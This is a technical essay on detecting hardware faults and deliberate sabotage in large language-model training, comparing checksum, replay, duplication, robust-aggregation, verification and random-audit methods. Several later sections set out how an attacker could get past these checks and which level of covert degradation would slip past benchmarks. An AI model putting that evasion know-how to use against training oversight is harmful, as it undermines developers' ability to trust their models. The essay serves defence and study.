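$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The software can reach the same totals without using $AB$ at all, by adding up the rows of $B$ first, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying by $A$:

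$$1 \times 11 + 2 \times 15 = 41, \qquad 3 \times 11 + 4 \times 15 = 93.$$

If a fault changes the 22 to 26, the top row of the product adds up to 45 and no longer matches 41. The second column also fails its check, adding up to 76 instead of 72. Together, the two mismatches show that the entry in the top row and second column is 4 too large.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ additions and multiplications. Checking the product by comparing row sums takes about $4n^2$, which is about 0.05% extra for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

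The check can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel, such as when one entry is 4 too large and another is 4 too small. It also can't detect a number in $B$ that was wrong before the multiplication began, because both calculations would use the same wrong number.

### Why short numbers cause false alarms

Rounding is a bigger problem for checksums in practice. In bfloat16, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so storing a result near 1,000 can change it by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, these errors would typically add up to about 74. A hardware error of 50 in one entry would be hard to distinguish from rounding, and an alarm threshold low enough to catch it would constantly flag healthy chips.

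Lei and colleagues confirmed this on a healthy GPU by flipping single bits in a bfloat16 matrix. The mismatch from a flip was smaller than the mismatches from rounding elsewhere in the product.

AEGIS avoids the problem by summing the rows before the GPU rounds the result to 16 bits. A GPU's matrix unit multiplies bfloat16 inputs but adds the products in 32 bits, so AEGIS can use the 32-bit values. In tests with injected errors about as large as the ordinary discrepancy between 32-bit sums, the 32-bit check caught nearly all the errors and the 16-bit check caught none. The 16-bit check did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In ByteDance's real training jobs, the team never found a faulty GPU using 16-bit sums.

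AEGIS uses a related shortcut for attention, the operation that lets each token draw on information from others. Attention gives each token a set of weights that add up to 1. In the backward pass, the GPU multiplies an incoming gradient $dO$ by the transposed table of weights, $P^T$, to get an outgoing gradient $dV$. Because each set of weights adds up to 1, the multiplication spreads the gradient among tokens without changing the column totals:

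$$\mathbf{1}^T dV = \mathbf{1}^T P^T dO = \mathbf{1}^T dO .$$

Comparing the two totals takes very little computation. It also tests the earlier calculations that produced the weights, because an error there would usually stop the weights from adding up to 1.

### Reusing work that training already repeats

Large models produce more intermediate results than GPU memory can hold, so training software usually discards many of them during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. On healthy hardware, the two versions should match bit for bit. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each version, so most of the redundant computation it needs is already part of training.

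An error early in a chain of operations changes every later result, so AEGIS needs to fingerprint only the last operation in the chain. Comparing these fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, while checksums and the warnings based on them found six. The comparison covers more kinds of operation, and AEGIS ran checksums on only a sample of calculations to save time.

When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy and repeats that part of the multiplication later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It reports an error only if the two results differ. This prevents most false alarms from rounding, but it may also hide real faults that produce the same wrong result both times. That may be part of the reason all the faults AEGIS confirmed were intermittent.

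Running the checks on every matrix multiplication slowed training by about 2.4% on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Leaving out the most awkward group of multiplications reduced this to about 1.6%. In production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs, sampling kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

Sampling works because faulty chips tend to make more than one error. If the software checks a fraction $s$ of the calculations, the chance that $k$ errors all go undetected is $(1-s)^k$. With 10% sampling, that chance is 90% for a single error but only 0.5% for 50 errors. A chip that made one error a month would probably go unnoticed, though it would do little harm.

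AEGIS detected all eight machines with known faults, while the diagnostics detected two. No single AEGIS check caught all eight. AEGIS's one known miss in production was a GPU that made errors in a part of the model it did not cover.

The system also caught a bug in the training software. The code had read invalid data and written outside its assigned memory, so the two versions of a result differed even though the chip was healthy. Most software faults would still go undetected, as they do in any replay that runs the same code.

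### Replaying a run after an alarm

A developer can also wait for a sign of trouble and then repeat part of the run to find the cause, but narrowing the search is hard. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, calculating a fingerprint after every operation increased the running time by 684%. Detailed monitoring also reduced the number of errors on two faulty GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the work. Their system, SDCHunter, therefore searches in two phases.

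In the first phase, SDCHunter splits the data-parallel replicas in half, starts both halves from the same checkpoint, and gives them the same text. It fingerprints only the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. A mismatch shows which replicas disagree and at which stage. If it is unclear which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines and compares all three.

Fingerprinting at these boundaries slowed the replay by 1.1 to 3.9%. The replay also uses the cluster without advancing training, but it takes fewer than 100 steps. Engineers can then remove the suspect machines and resume training within an hour of the alarm.

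In the second phase, which runs outside the training job, SDCHunter repeats the bad step on the suspect machines and on a healthy group, and fingerprints every intermediate result. The first result that differs between the two groups identifies the operation and the GPU at fault. This takes less than another hour, whereas ByteDance's engineers used to need several days.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected 100% of confirmed defective GPUs, while the offline tests detected between 20 and 37.5%. The 100% probably overstates SDCHunter's detection rate, because the test may have used GPUs that SDCHunter had already found, which would guarantee a perfect score. It had found 40 defective GPUs in production, and all the percentages in the comparison correspond to whole numbers out of 40. In a more independent test with injected errors, SDCHunter caught 91% of the errors, after three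 steps on average.

An older ByteDance method found a faulty machine by replaying work on the cluster divided in two different ways, for example into rows of machines and into columns. The faulty machine is where the bad row and bad column cross. The company sometimes saves time by removing more machines than necessary. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, engineers removed a whole group of eight machines even though usually only one or two were faulty.

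When Google repeats a suspicious training step, it compares checksums from each chip to find the source of any error. *Gemini 2.5* reports that about 0.25% of steps in one run were repeated, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors. At those rates, a run of a million steps would have 2,500 repeats and 150 real errors. A false alarm requires only one extra step, so Google can tolerate many of them.

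Within a few minutes, Google's engineers identified chips that had started making errors. In earlier runs this could take many hours, during which training stopped, and they then had to redo many steps. But Google's method relies on metrics looking wrong, so it may miss many small errors unless Google monitors signals more sensitive than the loss.

### Doing everything twice

The most thorough method, dual modular redundancy, is to perform every operation twice and compare the results. It needs no estimate of normal rounding error and no warning sign to start the check, but it doubles the arithmetic.

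*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a slowdown of 3 to 14%. Like AEGIS, it uses the intermediate results that training already calculates twice. It postpones the remaining checks until a GPU is waiting for others, as long as there is enough memory to hold the inputs. If memory runs out, it does some checks immediately, which delays training.

In one setup that Park and colleagues tested, duplicating every operation slowed training by about a quarter, from 122 tokens per second to 92, while the system they developed reached 113. Duplication didn't halve the speed because the GPUs already spent much of each step waiting while they exchanged numbers. The researchers tested three large models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but on at most 32 GPUs. ByteDance's runs use about 300 times as many, and the amount of waiting could be quite different at that scale.

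If both copies run on the same GPU, duplication can't reveal a consistent mistake like that of Google's encryption core, a weakness it shares with AEGIS's repeats. Comparing results from two GPUs would reveal such a mistake, unless both had the same fault.

Google's Ironwood chip gets around this with less overhead. Its vector unit, which handles arithmetic other than the large matrix multiplications, has many parallel lanes. The chip repeats a random sample of operations from odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones, so a defect in one lane makes the two results differ. The repeats run when the unit would otherwise be idle, and Google reports no loss of speed. Google also says the check has consistently found defective chips that passed every other test.

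Xia and colleagues duplicate only the part of the attention calculation where errors did the most lasting damage in their experiments. For the rest of the forward pass, their system relies on the activation monitor that compares replicas.

The system doesn't check the backward pass. Instead, it multiplies the loss by a power of two, which makes the gradients larger while the GPU calculates them. A flipped exponent bit is then more likely to shrink a number than to make it enormous, so errors still occur but do less harm. The whole system slowed training of two models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, by 1.7 to 6.8%.

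### Making every run repeatable

Comparing results assumes that two healthy GPUs agree, which isn't true by default. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. For example, bfloat16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

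GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and the software that moves data between machines may change its route when a network link slows down. For these reasons, the loss varied with the network layout in Zheng and colleagues' tests. To allow for such differences, engineers need a tolerance when comparing results, and small errors within it can go undetected. On one of the defective GPUs, the average error was less than 0.001.

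ByteDance avoids this by making training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same bits. Training still uses random choices, such as the order of the text, but the software records them so it can repeat them exactly. Engineers fixed which version of each operation the GPU runs and the order in which machines exchange and add numbers, and they rewrote some operations whose results depended on which thread finished first.

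The deterministic settings have to be on during the original run, because if engineers turned them on only after an alarm, the replay would use different operations from the ones that went wrong. At ByteDance, the settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The main burden is probably the engineering work to set them up. Google also made its training fully deterministic for the first Gemini models, which *Gemini* calls crucial to stable training.

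### Comparing cost, coverage and speed

| Method | When it runs | Slowdown | What it catches | Time to find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline diagnostics | Between jobs | None, but the GPU is out of service | 2 of 8 known faulty machines at ByteDance; 20–37.5% in a second test | Hours per GPU |
| AEGIS | Throughout training | 0.86% with sampling, about 2.4% with full checks | All 8 machines; one known miss in production | Usually within the step, if it checks the faulty calculation |
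| SDCHunter | After an alarm | 1.1–3.9% during the replay | 91% of injected errors | Under an hour to resume training, up to another hour to find the GPU |
| Google's step replay | After a suspicious metric | About 0.25% of steps repeated | Errors that disturb the metrics | Minutes |
| Ironwood's replay unit | Throughout training | None reported | A sample of vector operations | Not known |
| SpareTrain | Throughout training | 3–14% | Any error that differs between the two copies | Shortly after the operation |

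The percentages come from different hardware and different sets of faults, so small differences between them mean little. The methods also have different purposes, and ByteDance uses both. AEGIS can detect errors that no engineer has noticed, while SDCHunter finds the machine responsible for a known problem.

Sampled checks that slow training by 0.86% would add about 11 hours to a 54-day run. Full duplication, which slows training by 3 to 14%, would add 1.6 to 7.6 days. Zheng and colleagues estimated that one GPU with a rare fault could force a developer to repeat 1.51% of a run, or about 20 hours. A developer who expects even one such fault therefore has a good reason to use sampled checks. Full duplication would add two to nine times as much time as that fault, so it makes sense only for a developer who expects several such faults or has another reason to distrust the hardware.

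## Do these checks stop an attacker who knows about them?

These checks probably would not stop an attacker who can change the software that every machine runs. They were built to find worn or defective chips, so the engineers could assume that errors affect only a few machines, that two faulty machines make different errors, that a fault stays with its device, and that the checking software works. Tampering can break all four assumptions. Recomputing randomly chosen steps on a separate, trusted system would restore much of the protection. There appears to be no published test of a production detector against a deliberate attacker.

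### Errors on many machines

Averaging the replicas' gradients dilutes a modest error in one of them, but it does not protect against a replica that sends whatever an attacker wants. Researchers call such machines Byzantine, whether the cause is malice or a malfunction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine machine can set the average to any value. For example, if three replicas each send a gradient of 1, a fourth can make the average −1 by sending −7.

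A value of −7 is easy to spot beside three values of 1, so Blanchard and colleagues replaced the average with a rule called Krum, which ignores outliers. With $n$ replicas, of which up to $f$ may be dishonest, Krum gives each gradient $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|g_i - g_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to $g_i$. The gradient with the lowest score becomes the update. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a run with 100 replicas could tolerate 48 dishonest ones. It also requires that honest gradients don't vary too much and that the machine that combines them is reliable.

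Krum would be inefficient in a large run. With 100 replicas, it compares 4,950 pairs of gradients, each with as many numbers as the model has weights, then keeps one gradient and discards the other 99. A variant called MultiKrum can use several replicas' gradients. Practitioners often prefer it because it performs better, though it was not proved robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

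*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that rules like Krum can fail. Honest gradients differ because each replica processes different data, and small coordinated deviations can fit within that spread. The rules' designers had assumed that an attacker would need to make large changes. With 20% of the machines corrupt, the paper's attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier by 50% and got past the leading defences of the time.

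An operator would notice a drop that large. Baruch and colleagues considered attacks that only ruin a model "not very interesting" for this reason, and because the operator could then block groups of machines to find the ones responsible. Their result shows that a bad gradient can pass the aggregation rule, which is only one of the checks a developer has.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the weakness affects every rule that looks at one step at a time. For some problems, however long training continues, the loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount proportional to

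$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of dishonest machines, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Noisier gradients give the attacker more room.

In their repair, each replica sends a running average of its recent gradients, and the rule limits how far any replica can pull the result. Suppose honest gradients vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a dishonest replica adds 0.3 at every step. That bias is too small to detect in one step. Averaged over 100 steps, the honest variation shrinks to about 0.1 while the bias stays at 0.3, so the bias begins to stand out.

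Some robust rules also harm training when there is no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with half the examples from one class and a quarter from another. Under Krum and similar rules, the classifier learned only the two most common classes and ignored the other eight, because the rules treated gradients from rare examples as outliers. The researchers warn that the same problem may occur in language tasks. A developer who adopted Krum to prevent degradation could therefore get a model that handles rare subjects badly.

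Most of this theory is also meant for a different situation, in which outsiders own some of the machines and the attacker controls a minority. Inside a company's own cluster, someone who alters the training code controls all the replicas. No rule for combining gradients can help, because there are no uncorrupted gradients to choose from.

### Errors that move between machines

Giving the rule a memory works only if the same machines stay dishonest. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the dishonest group can change at every step, their limit applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) illustrates this with three machines trained for 3,000 steps on a problem with only two weights. When the dishonest machine changed over time, training drifted towards worse solutions, and stronger attacks made it drift further.

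Diagnosis at ByteDance similarly depends on the fault recurring. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU, so removing the GPU solved the problem. SDCHunter finds a faulty machine by reproducing the fault and comparing the replays with each other. If the cause were gone by then, the replays would all agree and the engineers would not know which machine to suspect.

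A stored fingerprint of the original result would restore the check. If the replay did not match the fingerprint, the developer would know that the original step had gone wrong, even if nobody could reproduce the fault. The developer could then discard that step and everything after it without knowing the cause.

### Errors that are the same everywhere

Comparing copies of a computation can show that they agree, but not that they are correct. This distinction hardly matters for natural faults, because two worn chips are very unlikely to produce the same wrong bits. But if a tampered library returns 0.97 instead of 1.00 on every GPU, all the replicas will agree on the wrong value, and adding more replicas won't reveal the error.

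Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that when every copy has the same corruption, the case "cannot be resolved by consensus". They then fall back on testing on machines known to be good and running the manufacturer's diagnostics. Both steps make sense for defective chips, but they would not expose tampered software because they test the chip rather than the program.

The defence against common-mode error is a second copy that does not share the cause. How much a comparison can reveal depends on what the two copies have in common:

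| What the two copies share | What a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same GPU and software | Faults that come and go |
| The same software and type of GPU | A defective GPU |
| Only the type of GPU, the data and the settings | Also tampered kernels, compilers and libraries |
| Only the data and the settings | Also a flaw in the chip's design |

None of these comparisons would reveal poisoned data or a harmful setting, because both copies would use the same data and settings. A mathematician found the Pentium's division error by repeating his calculations on an older type of processor, which is the comparison in the last row.

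Independent copies are hard to compare exactly because they round differently. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that performs every addition in a fixed order, so different GPUs return exactly the same result. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by around 60%. At that rate, a 54-day run would take about 86 days.

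If both copies use RepOps, a fault in RepOps itself would affect both in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal it. A developer could instead run the copies on unrelated code and allow small differences in their results, but a deviation smaller than the allowed difference would then pass. Zhou and colleagues got bit-for-bit matches across training frameworks, so a compromise may be to run the copies in different frameworks and require an exact match, provided the frameworks don't share kernels.

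### A checker the attacker can reach

AEGIS is part of the training software and runs on the GPUs it checks, so it has access to the real numbers during the calculation. But anyone who can alter the training software may be able to alter AEGIS or its reports. An attacker could also falsify the loss and the gradient norm, as Stuxnet falsified the readings at Natanz.

To protect the checker, the developer has to separate it from the training system. Different staff would maintain it on machines that the training engineers could not change, and no one person could alter both systems. Banerjee and Aarne call for access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats, all of which would help. Signing the software would not be enough, because a signature does not show what the code does.

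To keep a protected log, the training system could hash the weights and optimizer state at regular intervals and send each hash to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An intruder couldn't later swap in a different checkpoint unnoticed, because in practice nobody can find a second set of weights with the same hash. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model on a single Apple M3 chip, and many machines could share the work for a larger model.

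A tamper-evident log of weight hashes proves only that nobody has changed the record since the training system made it. If the training code corrupted the weights, the log contains hashes of the corrupted weights. Someone still has to recompute part of the run to check whether the weights are right.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a record that would not depend on the training software. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how those weights were produced. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

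Shavit designed his system to let governments check that developers were obeying rules on large training runs, so it guards against cheating by the developer. A developer worried about sabotage could use the same snapshots to protect itself, and an attacker would then have to compromise the firmware as well as the training code. But the system was only a proposal, with several technical problems still to solve.

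### Verifying training from outside

Other researchers have asked how a customer who pays someone else to train a model can check the work. They usually worry about a provider who does less training than promised. In that case and in sabotage, the customer wants to know whether the model really came from the stated starting weights, data and training steps.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed an answer called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, and a verifier repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most. The idea is that honest training normally changes the weights only a little at a time, so a forged record should contain suspiciously large jumps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that the method could also help defend distributed training against accidental or malicious corruption.

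Proof-of-learning can be cheated. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022) identified basic weaknesses in it and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises. A simpler objection is that there is no reason to expect covert degradation that is slight and steady to appear in the largest updates, so a verifier who checks only those would probably miss it.

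Cryptographic proofs offer much stronger guarantees. The trainer produces a short mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, and anyone can check it quickly. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a model with 125 million parameters, a proof of one training step takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years. Poolside's larger model has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

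Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues built, takes a cheaper approach called refereed delegation. The customer gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their final results match, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they differ.
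2. The providers repeat that interval and save more frequent checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough to find one disputed step among a million.
3. The providers send a hash for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation whose results differ.
4. The referee performs that single operation and sees which provider got it wrong.

Repeating intervals to locate the step requires each provider to redo less than 1.1% of the original work. The result is guaranteed to be correct if at least one provider is honest, which is a much weaker condition than Krum's honest majority.

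Verde still depends on providers disagreeing. If every provider installed the same tampered library, their results would match and the referee would have nothing to examine. Verde also at least doubles the computation, and with RepOps the total might be more than three times that of an ordinary run. Few frontier developers would accept that for a complete run, but Arun and colleagues also suggest using Verde for occasional audits, which is much more realistic.

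### How strong is a random audit?

In a random audit, the developer recomputes a small sample of training steps on an independent system and compares the results with the record. If the developer audits a fraction $s$ of the steps and $k$ steps are corrupt, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-s)^k .$$

With 1% of steps audited and 300 corrupt steps, the chance of auditing at least one corrupt step is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The table applies the formula to a run of a million steps over 54 days. The last column assumes that tampered code corrupts every step from some point onwards, and excludes the time the audit itself takes.

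| Share of steps audited | Steps recomputed | Corrupt steps needed for a 95% chance of detection | Time for that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 23 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 | 1.6 days |

Even 100 recomputed steps would probably expose persistent tampering within two days. Rare corruption needs a larger sample, but it also does less damage. Altenbernd's results imply that setting a million-step run back by 5% would take about 1,250 faults. If each fault corrupted one step, an audit of 1% of steps would have about a one in 290,000 chance of missing them all. A more efficient attack would need fewer corrupt steps, and nobody has measured how few would be enough in a large model.

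A 1% audit needs only modest extra computing, about 160 similar GPUs throughout a run on 16,384. Moving the data is harder, because each audited step needs the complete state from just before it. For 225.8 billion 32-bit weights, plus the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, that state is about 2.7 terabytes per step. The developer could copy less data by auditing 100 blocks of 100 consecutive steps. But if all 300 corrupt steps came together, the developer would have only about a 4% chance of finding them, so it is better to spread the audited steps out.

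The 95% figure holds only under several conditions:

- **The recomputation must reveal the corruption.** If the two systems round differently and the comparison notices only one corrupt step in ten, the chance of catching any of the 300 falls from 95% to 26%.
- **The attacker must not know which steps the developer will audit.** The developer can choose them at random after the protected log has recorded the result.
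- **The auditing system must not share the tampered component.** Otherwise it will reproduce the error and approve the step.
- **The data and settings must come from a trusted source.** An audit tests only the calculation.

Google's replays depend on the metrics looking suspicious, which a saboteur would try to prevent. A random audit avoids this problem, and the developer can publish the whole method and keep only the choice of steps secret.

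A failed audit would not prove sabotage, because hardware errors also cause failures. At the rate implied by Google's figures, about 150 hardware errors in a million steps, auditing 1% of the steps would find one or two of these errors in a million-step run. The developer could look for the cause by repeating the step with the original software on other machines. If their results matched the audit, the original GPU was probably faulty. If they all reproduced the original wrong answer, the cause would be something they shared, most likely the software. The code's history would then show who had changed it, but not whether the change was a mistake.

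### No test against a deliberate attacker

The production detectors have been tested only on natural faults and artificial errors. That is a reasonable test for broken chips, but an attacker who had read the papers on AEGIS and SDCHunter would know what each system covers and would not behave randomly.

Rahaman and colleagues came closest to an adversarial test with their malicious add-on. They tested it against malware scanners, data filters and tools that inspect finished models, but not against a detector of silent errors, so nobody knows whether AEGIS would have detected it.

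Other defenses have fared poorly against attackers who knew about them. Baruch and colleagues got past Krum two years after its publication, and researchers found serious weaknesses in proof-of-learning within about a year. Both had come with arguments that cheating would be difficult. Random audits rest on simpler reasoning, but their strength depends on practical details that a formula can't settle, such as whether the auditing system is really independent.

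Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. These exercises could include a test of the checks on computation. A team with an ordinary engineer's access could alter the software for a small training run while the usual monitoring was on, and the developer could see whether anybody noticed and how long it took. Because the model would be small, the developer could also do a reference run to measure how much damage the team had done.

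## Would evaluations reveal a weaker model?

Evaluations would reveal a badly weakened model, but they would probably miss damage equivalent to losing a tenth or even a quarter of the training. A benchmark score doesn't show how well the model would have done after a clean run, and small shortfalls are hard to distinguish from chance. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that made its Claude models worse for weeks, even though the company knew how well the same models had worked before.

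### How many questions does it take?

Most benchmarks are lists of questions, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. Another list of similar questions would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ unrelated questions correctly, the standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.45 points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 67% to 73%.

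Comparing two models takes more questions, because both scores vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the number. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.42}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

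questions, where $\delta$ is the gap.

The developer needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when the developer compares the models question by question. If the correlation between the two models' results is $\rho$, the comparison needs $1 - \rho$ times as many questions as it would with separate sets. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.

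| True gap | Questions per model, separate sets | Same questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,300 | 660 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 4,100 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 16,500 |
| 0.5 points | 132,000 | 66,000 |

Few benchmarks are this large. Madaan, Singh and colleagues studied 13 common ones in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). The largest, a general knowledge test called MMLU, has 14,042 questions, and the programming test HumanEval has 164. The 13 have about 60,000 questions in total, so a developer who combined them could detect a one-point gap if the damage affected every subject equally.

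A benchmark is less precise when many of its questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was about three times the simple estimate, so a test with this structure would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as the simple estimate implies.

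A model can also answer the same question differently each time. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, describes testing each model three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on the least stable benchmark. Asking each question several times reduces this variation.

These calculations all assume that the developer has a second model to compare with, but after a suspect training run, the developer usually has only that run's model.

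### Healthy runs also differ

Training the same model twice gives two slightly different models, because the starting weights are random and the training text is usually in a different order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag (about 10,000 questions), 0.8 on a science test (1,165 questions), and 1.1 on HumanEval. So a one-point drop in a single run would stand out on HellaSwag but not on the other two tests.

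Estimates of this variation differ a lot. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, although their scores on a grammar test were up to 1.6 points apart. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that chance alone can change the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2 to 4%. Averaging several benchmarks cancels some of the noise, which may explain part of the difference.

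Fine-tuning can be even noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

A healthy setup occasionally produces a clearly bad model. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten largest models had loss spikes and finished well below the others. Nobody had sabotaged them, so an engineer with one disappointing run could reasonably blame bad luck.

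Even runs with similar accuracy often chose different answers, and their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer therefore can't treat changed answers as a sign of tampering.

Nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs at the scale of today's largest models. If scores vary less between large runs, a developer could detect smaller damage, but a developer with only one run can't measure the variation.

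### The test can matter more than the damage

The format of a test can change a score by far more than a cautious saboteur would. Madaan and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on MMLU in two formats. It scored 78.7% when the prompt listed the four possible answers and the model chose a letter, and 60.6% when the software instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. A developer who compares scores from two reports has to check that both used the same format.

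On some tests, a damaged model and a healthy one also get the same score for much of a run, because both are guessing. The ten 7-billion-parameter models were still guessing on the letter version of MMLU after 210 billion tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model that the team trained for longer scored near chance until about 800 billion tokens, then improved suddenly.

A developer can get more information from each question by recording the probability the model gives to an answer, instead of only marking it right or wrong. On the science test, this raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation between runs from 46 to 382. That ratio exaggerates the benefit, because the new average score was only 0.268 and guessing would give about 0.25. The models scored about 17 standard deviations above guessing by the old method and about 26 by the new one.

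An overall score can also hide damage confined to one area. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice and found that their behaviour changed mainly in a few areas, such as compliance with harmful requests. He found that a single score across all his questions would have missed these changes.

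One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, the difference grew steadily with the share of harmful examples. Kaplan studied behaviour, not ability, but reasoning might also compensate for a modest loss of ability, so testing a model both ways would be a sensible precaution.

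Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, acknowledges in a separate essay that some attacks could make a model worse in real use without lowering its benchmark scores.

### How much training does a small loss cost?

A small increase in loss can represent a large amount of wasted training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for the final loss of a language model, now called the Chinchilla formula after a model they trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version, with two of its constants rounded, is

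$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.3658}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that remains however large the run is. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and suppose that sabotage raises its final loss by 0.01:

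1. Without sabotage, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974.
2. With sabotage, the loss is 1.984. The model is the same size, so the extra 0.01 has to go into the third term, which rises from 0.075 to 0.085.
3. A clean run would have a third term of 0.085 after about 1.0 trillion tokens.
4. The other 0.4 trillion tokens were wasted, which is 29% of the training, or about 16 days of a 54-day run.

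The loss rose by only half a percent. No formula reliably converts that into a benchmark score, and Allen-Zhu warns that loss is a poor guide to abilities such as reasoning. As a rough illustration, an extra 0.01 of loss means the model typically assigns about 1% less probability to the correct next token. If the same happened to the token that answers a multiple-choice question, a score of 70% would fall to 69.3%.

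| Rise in loss | Training wasted, corrected fit | Training wasted, original fit | Illustrative drop from 70% | Questions per model to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 2% | 0.07 points | 6.7 million |
| 0.005 | 16% | 11% | 0.35 points | 270,000 |
| 0.01 | 29% | 21% | 0.7 points | 68,000 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 49% | 2.1 points | 7,700 |

The middle two rows should interest a saboteur most. The developer would lose between a tenth and about a third of its training, but the drop in score would be too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect, even with a healthy model available for comparison. A rise of 0.001 wastes too little training to be worth much risk, and a rise of 0.03 lowers scores enough that a few large benchmarks could detect it.

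Long tasks may be more sensitive than the table suggests. If a task takes 20 correct steps and each becomes 1% less likely to succeed, the success rate falls by about 18%. Many steps in a long task are easy for the model, though, so the real effect could be much smaller.

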